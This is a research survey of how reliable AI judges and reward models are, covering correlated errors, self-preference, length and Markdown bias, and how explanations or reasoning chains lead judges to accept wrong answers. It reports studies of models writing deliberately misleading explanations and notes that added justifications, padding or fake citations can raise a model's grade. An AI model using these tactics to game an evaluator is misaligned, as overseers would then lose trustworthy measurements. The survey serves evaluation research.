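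Zhou and colleagues' results are harder to explain away, because their problems are the same for every generator and lucky right answers don't enter the TNR. Sensible guessing could still explain part of them, since a judge that trusts well-written answers will accept more of everything a strong model writes. In signal detection terms, that would lower the judge's threshold for accepting an answer and leave its discernment ($d'$) unchanged. But the TPR started at 0.95, so when the TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17, $d'$ could have stayed the same only if the TPR rose to 0.999. The TPR did approach 1 for the strongest generators, but it is unlikely to have risen that far. The judges probably became both more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect if the errors were harder to see.

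### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge that works out its own answer will tend to accept a wrong answer that matches it, so it matters how often models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% for random picks. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

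Another reason strong generators are hard to judge is that their mistakes are more likely to be ones a strong judge would also make. Errors in the answer key may exaggerate this effect, because when the key is wrong, all the good models will agree on the same "wrong" option.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, grading other models against its answers. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because they got credit for mistakes they shared with it. It underrated more accurate models because they got no credit when they were right and the judge was wrong. The distortion may be smaller with real judges, which read the whole answer and can be persuaded to correct a mistake.

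Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in judges that did read the answers. The more closely a generator's solutions resembled the judge's own, measured by embedding similarity, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Judges improved the results of other families' generators the most and their own the least. Better problem solvers accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. The best choice is therefore a strong judge from a different family than the generator. Judging helped more in mathematics and logic than on questions that require recalling facts.

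Evidence suggests that switching model families is only a partial remedy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a decision model that writes no text, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Moving to each vendor's more expensive model didn't remove the overlap. The paper counts disagreement with human raters as error and notes that unstated conventions among the raters could explain part of the result.

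Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the overlap. In a group of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\rho$, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which gives about 3.5. Agreement among several judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and probably weakest for errors that all strong models tend to make.

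### Do judges favor their own answers?

A judge's failure to notice its own mistakes is easy to confuse with self-preference, or favoring an answer because the judge wrote it. The usual test for self-preference shows a judge its own wrong answer next to another model's right one and records how often it picks its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the judge got all of these questions wrong, so it might pick the wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

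Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measures the difference:

$$\text{self-preference} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer over the right one, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that it picks another model's wrong answer over the same right one. For Qwen2.5-72B on exam questions from MMLU, $p_{\text{own}}$ was 62% and $p_{\text{other}}$ was about 43%. The 62% alone would overstate self-preference, because only the 19-point difference is related to authorship.

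Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained, and on MMLU it grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19 for the largest, although the last figure comes from only 50 questions. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior summaries than those of other models. Having the judges reason first didn't reliably help, and it seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

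These are older models, but *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, offers a little evidence on newer ones. It uses leading models to grade responses that include their own. The individual judges were not much more lenient toward their own model family, and comparisons between models stayed stable when the researchers changed how they combined the judges. Self-preference is therefore a minor problem compared with the errors that judges miss regardless of which model made them.

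### Stronger models asked to defend a wrong answer

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that stronger models write more convincing wrong answers. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, had GPT-3.5 and three Llama-2 models write over 10,000 misleading explanations for exam questions, arguing that wrong answers were right or that right answers were wrong. The same four models then judged the answers with and without these explanations. All four were effective at misleading the judges, and GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell from near 70% to about 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But more capable writers misled the judges less often, with a correlation of −0.87.

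Part of the reason was that GPT-3.5 often failed to argue for its assigned side. The researchers read 480 explanations without knowing which model had written them and found this failure in 15.8% of GPT-3.5's explanations, compared with 4 to 6% for the Llama models. Without these cases, the correlation shrank to −0.46, with an uncertainty of 0.26. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, three of them from one family.

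The experiment also measures how well a model argues for an answer it would otherwise reject, and it may argue less persuasively for such an answer than for its own mistakes. This is consistent with the finding, in the section on building test pairs, that GPT-4o's deliberately wrong options tempted students less than GPT-3.5's did. It is a reason to test judges on a strong generator's real mistakes instead of asking it to invent some.

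The misleading explanations fooled more capable judges somewhat less often (the correlation between ability and how often a judge was fooled was stronger than −0.45), but they fooled every judge often.

### Right rankings from wrong verdicts

A judge that favors stronger models can still rank models correctly, and the bias may help it do so. Suppose one model is right on 80% of questions and another on 60%, independently of each other. Exactly one of them is right on 44% of questions, and in 73% of those cases it is the stronger one. If a judge picks the right answer 90% of the time when only the stronger model is right, but 40% of the time when only the weaker one is, nearly a quarter of its verdicts in those cases are wrong. It still prefers the stronger model in 82% of those cases, so it ranks the two correctly but somewhat exaggerates the gap.

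Stephan and colleagues' large judges consistently favored the more accurate of two models, and their judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of the pairings. On four of Remeli and Hardt's five benchmarks, the judge gpt-oss-20b misordered only 6 to 9% of model pairs by accuracy. The fifth, SimpleQA, covers obscure facts, and the judge itself answered just 4.9% of its questions correctly. It still misordered only 20% of model pairs there when it compared answers in pairs, compared with 38% when it judged them one at a time.

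Almost 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones. The judge put 16% of model pairs in the wrong order using only those comparisons, and 10% using all of them. So the more accurate model tends to win even when its answer is no more correct than its rival's. Weaker models often fail to stop after the final answer and repeat themselves, which gives the judge one clue. In an experiment with o3, a strong judge, adding such repetition to an answer lowered its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong, but had no clear effect when exactly one was right.

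Rankings of this kind depend on better models also looking better. A model trained to win comparisons could look better without being better, a possibility Remeli and Hardt didn't test. Accurate rankings also don't help with best-of-N sampling, where every candidate comes from the same model and the judge has no ability gap to go by. Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict 49.5% of the time when it judged pairs of solutions that Qwen 2.5 72B had written to the same MATH problem, one right and one wrong.

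## How length, formatting and tone win votes for wrong answers

Long, tidy answers often come from better models, so a judge that favors them may be responding to the style or to the content that tends to come with it. To find out which, a tester can change an answer's form while keeping its claims the same. If the judge consistently prefers one version, the form must be the reason. That preference does no harm when both versions are right, so the test that matters here is whether a wrong answer rewritten in the preferred form now beats a right one.

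### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, runs this test on 1,327 questions about chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote every answer except the harmful ones, so a reward model gains little by recognizing a stronger model's writing. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o several times and kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they inserted factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. For safety, the wrong answer refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

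By default, GPT-4o writes detailed answers in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The researchers had it strip the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. Three right and three wrong answers give nine pairs per question:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
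| **Right: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

If $A_{ij}$ is the reward model's accuracy in row $i$ and column $j$, the three scores are

$$\text{Easy} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{21} + A_{31} + A_{32}) \qquad \text{Normal} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{11} + A_{22} + A_{33}) \qquad \text{Hard} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{12} + A_{13} + A_{23})$$

A reward model that judged answers by style alone would be right on 100% of easy pairs, about 50% of normal ones and 0% of hard ones, so its average would be 50%, the same as guessing. One that judged by content would do well on all three, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out.

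Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, for an average of 70.1%. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on hard pairs.

A rough model shows how much style counted. Suppose that being right adds $c$ to an answer's lead over its rival, that better style adds $s$, and that the rest is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

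$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(c + s) \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(c) \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(c - s)$$

Skywork's scores fit $c \approx 0.6$ and $s \approx 0.66$, so better style raised a score about as much as being right did. These figures pool four very different domains, though. On safety, Skywork's average was 95.7%, even though the Markdown versions are more than ten times as long as the concise ones. On code, the Markdown versions are only about a third longer, yet its hard accuracy was 30.7%. Its hard accuracy on mathematics was 28.4%. The size of the style gap therefore mattered less than whether the model could detect the error. Nemotron-4-340B scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety.

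RM-Bench doesn't hold content perfectly fixed. A summary of a proof leaves out steps, so a judge may reasonably trust it less. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, which gives the wrong answers a small advantage even in "normal" pairs. In mathematics, the Markdown version is 44% longer than the plain one, so the two differ in length as well as formatting.

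### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best reward models have since almost closed the gap. The 2025 scores below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), as do those for INF-ORM.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2023 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2024 | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
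| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (40M) | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first and last models share a base, Llama 3.1 8B, so the 47-point gain came from training, which used tens of millions of preference pairs. The same paper gives only averages for two prompted judges, 73.1% for GPT-4o and 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small differences between papers mean little, since InternLM2-20B's reward model has a hard accuracy of 50.7% in RM-Bench's own table and 62.8% in the Skywork paper.

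Many reward models still in use are far from the top score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five in *BiasReducer* and found accuracies between 45% and 60% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. They also built a test from human votes in a public chatbot arena, using pairs where voters rejected the longer or better-formatted answer. The five models agreed with these votes only 20% to 51% of the time. The votes may be noisy, but even if they were random, a model indifferent to style would score about 50%. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 60% on RM-Bench's hard pairs and 23% on this test, so an acceptable RM-Bench score doesn't guarantee resistance to style elsewhere.

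### Which features go with a judge's preferences

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. They then predicted each judge's overall choice from its own attribute judgments:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) \approx \sigma(b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ records which answer has more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the fitted weights and $b$ is a constant. The weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

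When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons, but only 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for whether the final answer was correct. They mostly agreed on surface features and disagreed most on some of the attributes that should have decided the verdict.

The weights are correlations. Longer answers also tend to be more detailed and complete, and a regression can't reliably separate the effects of these traits on the judge. Style differences in the pairs that Cao and colleagues took from RM-Bench made the right answers highly predictable, and several judges scored almost perfectly on them after the researchers refitted the weights. If the right and wrong answers in a test set always differ in style in the same way, a judge can pass without checking any facts, which is why RM-Bench's full matrix includes style differences in both directions.

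### Length

Correlational and experimental results differ especially widely for length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench. It was below 0.011 for every judge, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they conclude that length bias is now small, at least with the one prompt they used.

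Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran an experiment instead. A model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, and judges compared each expansion with its original. Another 50 pairs had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. The preference score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference. Five judges appear in both studies:

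| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favor padded answers, even though their judgments on MT-Bench have almost no correlation with answer length. A near-zero correlation doesn't show that a judge ignores length, because the longer answers in a dataset may happen to be worse in other ways.

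Reports that newer judges prefer shorter answers rest on weaker evidence. Claude's −0.12 means six more votes for the short version than for the long one, which could easily be chance. One passage in Soumik's paper still describes a preference for conciseness in all five models, but it comes from an earlier analysis that confused the longer answer with the answer in a particular position, and the corrected figures contradict it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had already found that some judges of that time turned against very long answers while others liked them. Because the direction depends on the judge, a tester has to measure it for the one they use.

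These preferences concern answers of equal merit. The length and style scores in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* show whether padding or formal wording can rescue a wrong answer, since they count a pair only if the judge is right both before and after the change. On the 245 pairs selected by judges' errors, the scores were:

| Judge | After formal rewriting | After padding the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
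| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 20% |

To get its first score, Llama must have judged at least 74% of the original pairs correctly, so padding changed its verdict from right to wrong on at least 42% of all pairs. The same calculation gives at least 16% for GPT-4o, although that model did not favor padded answers in Soumik's test. Perhaps padding also helps a wrong answer by making the error harder to notice among true statements, which would work even on a judge that doesn't favor longer answers. All of these scores are lower than they would be in ordinary use because the pairs were selected to be difficult.

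Length can also matter when nobody has padded anything. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compare summaries of news articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, though winners were only about 13 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. This shows that the extra words mattered, though some may have carried real information. With length equalized, the judges often chose by position instead. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same slot before and after the summaries were swapped in up to 53% of pairs.

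### Markdown

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 would mean it chose the formatted version 88% of the time if there were no ties. Readers may like formatting too, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, but the gap between them and those four judges is too wide to be explained by a shared taste for formatting.

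A judge's preference between two equally good answers may work only as a tiebreaker. Similarly, when Remeli and Hardt added repetition to answers, it clearly hurt them only when both answers were right or both were wrong. In reward models, formatting and length together can outweigh an error. Soumik's Markdown pairs don't test whether the same is true of prompted judges, because neither answer in them is wrong.

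### Tone, fluency and authority

When Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, judges tended to favor the emotional version less, especially when it sounded fearful. The rewriting changed between 20% of verdicts (for ChatGPT) and 35% (for Qwen2-72B), while repeating the comparison without an edit changed at most 3%. A wrong answer in a neutral tone can therefore benefit when the right one sounds upset.

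There is less evidence on assertiveness, because removing a "usually" changes the claim as well as the tone. In 38 of the 245 pairs in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the wrong answer is an overclaim of this kind. GPT-4o-mini picked the qualified answer in 49% of those 38 pairs, GPT-4o in 63%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 90% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 96%. So unwarranted certainty does win votes from some judges, but the better ones in this group mostly chose the qualified answer.

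The effect of fluency is just as hard to isolate. The formal rewriting in the same paper made both answers sound more authoritative, so it tests whether polish hides an error, not whether the more polished answer wins. LLMBar comes closer to testing that, since many of its right answers are less polished than their rivals. The best current judges get about 91% of its pairs right. Word choice can also predict verdicts, as the previous section described, but that doesn't show what caused them.

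Invented citations have a clearer effect. Ye and colleagues added a fake source to an answer and counted how often each judge changed its verdict. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts, GPT-4o 21% and Claude 3.5 14%. When they judged unedited pairs from the same kind of data a second time, they changed 9%, 8% and 9%. The increase with a fake source was therefore about 24 points for ChatGPT, 14 for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude. GPT-4-Turbo showed no visible difference, changing 15% with a fake citation and 14% without one. Fake books and quotations swayed the judges more than fake web addresses. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

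Labels outside the answer also influence judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented authors to answers and swapped them. GPT-4o and Gemini favored answers labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model, and both over answers of unknown origin. For explanations written for lay readers, the researchers added an "expert" label, which ranked highest. On creative writing, swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted verdicts by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. Neither judge ever mentioned the label in its reasons, citing clarity or completeness instead. In the examples from Ye and colleagues, by contrast, judges openly praised the fake citations. A judge's explanation may therefore reveal the influence of fake citations but not that of author labels.

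### When style is fair evidence

A judge that can't tell which answer is correct has some reason to look at style, since people and models that write carefully often get their facts right too. How much weight style deserves depends on how often it points to the right answer. If the better-styled answer is right in a share $q$ of cases, the ideal style bonus in the model used above for RM-Bench is

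$$s = \frac{1}{2c}\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

In RM-Bench, the better-styled answer is correct exactly half of the time, so the ideal bonus for style is zero. Skywork's bonus of 0.66 would be about right if that answer were correct 70% of the time. The ideal bonus is also close to zero in best-of-N sampling if all the candidates come from one model and share its style. JudgeBench's right and wrong answers, for instance, have almost the same average length. The formula also implies that the bonus should shrink as $c$ grows, because indirect clues add little when a judge can detect the error.

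The length bonus can also become a penalty. Cao and colleagues found that wordier answers tended to be preferred in Nectar, a set of preference data, but rejected in PPE's best-of-K questions, so no fixed correction for length suits both. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs but lowered it on the easy ones. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes the same problem in reward models that penalize verbosity, which can make a long correct answer lose to a short wrong one. SOLAR seems to have this bias against length, since it scores lower on easy pairs than on hard ones.

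Length is most useful as evidence of quality when the extra text adds content. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and paired each with the original. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which had shown no clear preference for padding, so a judge can reward completeness without rewarding length for its own sake.

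## How explanations and reasoning make a wrong answer convincing

Many judges accept more wrong answers when an explanation comes with them, even though the explanation must contain a false claim or a bad step, which should give the judge more chances to find the error. The stronger judges that catch more errors when given explanations also start rejecting correct answers.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

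The most careful test of this uses JUPE, a set of image questions that Cai and colleagues built for the experiment behind the signal-detection example above. The images are medical scans, charts, and pictures in which models tend to report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They saw the image and question but no reference answer. They also rated the same answers with explanations of 80 to 100 words added. Since the answers didn't change, any shift in the average rating must come from the explanations.

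Some explanations were plain justifications, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote after being given the answer and told to say why it was right. Others were the reasoning the model wrote while reaching the answer. The model also rewrote that reasoning to be deliberately persuasive, using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority. For example, one question asks which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per capita in 2016. The plain justification for "Ethiopia" is based on the values at the ends of the lines. A persuasive version uses the same values but also appeals to a "standard everyone would agree on".

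There were also two controls: an uninformative text about "key visual elements" that fits any question, and the reasoning from a different question in the same field.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (TNR) | Right answers accepted (TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 88.3% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 87.4% |
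| Empty text | 45.5% | 74.9% |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 46.0% |

All three kinds of supporting explanation lowered TNR by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36 to 39% of the time once a supporting explanation came with it, compared with 10% for the empty text.

Plain accuracy barely reflects this shift, as was true of balanced accuracy in the earlier example. It fell by less than 2 points from 58.3%, and for Gemma 3 27B it rose while the model rejected fewer wrong answers. The shift still distorts the grades when a judge is used to grade a model. In the main set, 46.7% of the answers are right. At the average rates in the table, the judges would pass 66.5% of the answers without explanations and 78.3% with plain justifications. A model could therefore raise its grade by nearly 12 points by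 adding plain justifications to its answers.

### What makes the explanation work

The empty text had little effect, and reasoning from another question made the judges reject more than half of the right answers. So the judges respond to the content of the explanations, specifically to support for the particular answer. The empty text isn't a perfect control, because human raters also found it less readable than the supporting explanations (3.2 out of 5, against about 4.7). But they rated the mismatched reasoning 4.1 for readability, and it had the opposite effect to the supporting explanations, so readability can't be the main cause.

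Techniques that added more rhetoric did not mislead the judges more. Three models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the fall in TNR. Threats, which had the highest rating, lowered TNR by 15.2 points, and packing in information, which had the lowest, lowered it by 14.4. However, the persuasion was mild, with no technique averaging more than 3 on the five-point scale, and the rewrites had to keep the original evidence and invent nothing. More aggressive persuasion might mislead judges more. Still, a filter for manipulative language would miss most of this problem, since a plain justification works about as well.

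### Which judges resisted

The eight open models lost about 20 points of TNR on average, and most of the six proprietary ones lost between 4 and 13. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers when a plain justification was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% (6 more answers), and Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5% (10 more answers). Both judges also rejected more wrong answers with the empty text. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems little affected by what an explanation contains. Luna became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones when any relevant or empty text came with the answer, and it is unclear why.

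Neither exception held on a second set of 120 questions, about objects in everyday photographs. There, plain justifications lowered TNR by 1.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.2 for Luna, well below the average of 15.5 points for the 12 judges tested. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered average TNR by a further 7.2 points, even though the box marked the wrong object when the answer was wrong.

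Judges sometimes accept wrong answers even to questions they can answer correctly. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly on its own, but as a judge it accepted 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 20% with one.

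In the main test, the judge saw the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When six open judges saw them merged into one response, as in an ordinary chatbot reply, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, instead of about 14. Asking these judges to reason before the verdict still left an increase of about 11 points.

### Warnings in the prompt

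The obvious remedy is to warn the judge. On ten of the judges, Cai and colleagues tried five additions to the prompt, each a single sentence. These are the average results with persuasive explanations:

| Sentence added to the prompt | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation shown | 40.2% | 77.5% |
| None | 24.4% | 88.7% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 85.7% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 86.7% |
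| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 88.3% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 88.8% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 88.2% |

The best sentence recovered 6 of the 16 points lost, but its effect depended on the judge. Asking for caution raised Gemma 3 12B's TNR from 25.8% to 48.5%, slightly above its level without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's from 12.5% to 11.5%. Gemma also rejected 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%, so it had become stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Summarizing the explanation helped Gemini 3 Flash by 11 points and hurt Gemma 3 27B by 9, a difference the average hides.

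This was a weak test of having the judge find its own answer first. The same prompt required the judge to output only a letter, and the proprietary models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so most of the judges could do little reasoning before answering.

### Judges shown a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write chains of reasoning much longer than JUPE's 100-word explanations, and often reconsider along the way. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether text-only judges benefit from seeing these chains. Ten judges assessed answers to factual and mathematical questions, first without and then with the generator's reasoning. The judges had to give their verdicts without any reasoning of their own.

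Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. As a judge, it marked 57.8% of the answers correct when given the answers alone and 88.0% when also given the reasoning. The table shows results for five judges without and with the reasoning. The last three columns are derived from the error rates in the paper.

| Judge | Answers passed | TNR | TPR | Correct among those passed |
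|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 14% | 84% → 96% | 34% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 42% → 26% | 94% → 94% | 33% → 28% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 70% → 71% | 89% → 83% | 47% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 55% → 77% | 91% → 75% | 38% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 71% → 92% | 91% → 56% | 49% → 69% |

When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, 25% of the answers it approved were correct, compared with 23% of all answers, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Tu and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning can mislead a weak judge because it stays coherent after an early error. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is, the generator placed the song on the wrong album and then justified the wrong name with a plausible story.

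The stronger judges became more selective, and Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. That gain is less impressive given that a judge that rejected every answer would score 77% here. Claude rejected 81 more wrong answers, but also 40 more of the 116 right ones. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 77%, and DeepSeek's rose from 73% to 76%. The reasoning clearly made Claude and DeepSeek stricter, but there is little sign that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Strictness can still be useful if Claude is filtering these answers for a user, because 69% of those it passed would be correct instead of 49%, though it would discard nearly half of the correct ones.

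On easy questions, accuracy can overstate a judge's ability to spot wrong answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning. But it marked 99% of the answers correct, and a judge that marked every answer correct would score 94%.

Strong judges also react to how a reasoning chain reads. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues started each chain with four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's pass rate dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek's dropped from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers in this sample were right, DeepSeek must have rejected nearly all of the right ones. Making the inserted sentences false had no consistent further effect. When they came at the end instead, GPT-4o's pass rate fell less,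 to 39.2%. A judge that distrusts muddled reasoning will catch some wrong answers, but it will also reject right ones whose reasoning is muddled.

Strong judges have less reason to distrust a strong generator's reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge passed more answers after seeing the reasoning, including the strong judges that had become stricter after seeing Qwen's. This fits the earlier finding that strong models' errors tend to be coherent.

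### How far the image results apply to text

Weak text judges' scores move in the same direction as in JUPE, but not by the same amount. Qwen3-8B's true negative rate fell 36 points on factual questions, nearly three times JUPE's average drop, while DeepSeek's and Claude's rose more than 20 points. The studies differ in their questions, generators and explanation lengths as well as in whether they use images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the image.

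JUPE's judges also often couldn't answer the questions themselves, averaging 52% accuracy on the main set. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 of the judges a blank image, a plain justification lowered their TNR by 23 points, compared with 17 points when they saw the real one. An explanation seems to influence a judge more when the judge has less to check it against.

Text can make checking easier because a judge can compare a claim with the passage it concerns. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played a court judge ruling on an argument with a planted error, with the correct record available. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings adopted the error, and three models made most of those. The models may have remembered the cases instead of checking the record. Telling the models that they had a duty to check raised the share of rulings that explicitly corrected the error from 9% to 25%,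 but it didn't change how often rulings adopted the error.

A judge can have the relevant text and still go wrong when it must also work out how a rule applies. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a ruling. Human examiners found that GPT-4.1's ruling looked most like a real one but contained deeply flawed legal analysis. The model used as an examiner gave too much credit for style and length and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as close to passing. The wrong conclusion came with pages of professional-looking argument, so this case is closer to JUPE's plain justifications than to a single false statement that contradicts a record.

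### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Whether a judge should reject a right answer with faulty reasoning depends on the task. Tu and colleagues argue that if the task is to decide whether the final answer is correct, the reasoning is only evidence, and rejecting a correct answer over a bad step is an error. With a tutor's explanation or a mathematical proof, the reasoning is part of what the user asked for, so the judge has to check it.

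In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models can recognize flawed explanations they wrote themselves. They asked ten models to give a correct answer with a wrong explanation, presented as if it were sound. They then showed each model its own text and asked whether it combined a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. The models said yes 79% of the time on average, ranging from 47% for GPT-5 to 100% for GPT-4o. When the explanation was supposed to be incomplete instead of wrong, they said yes only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both tests.

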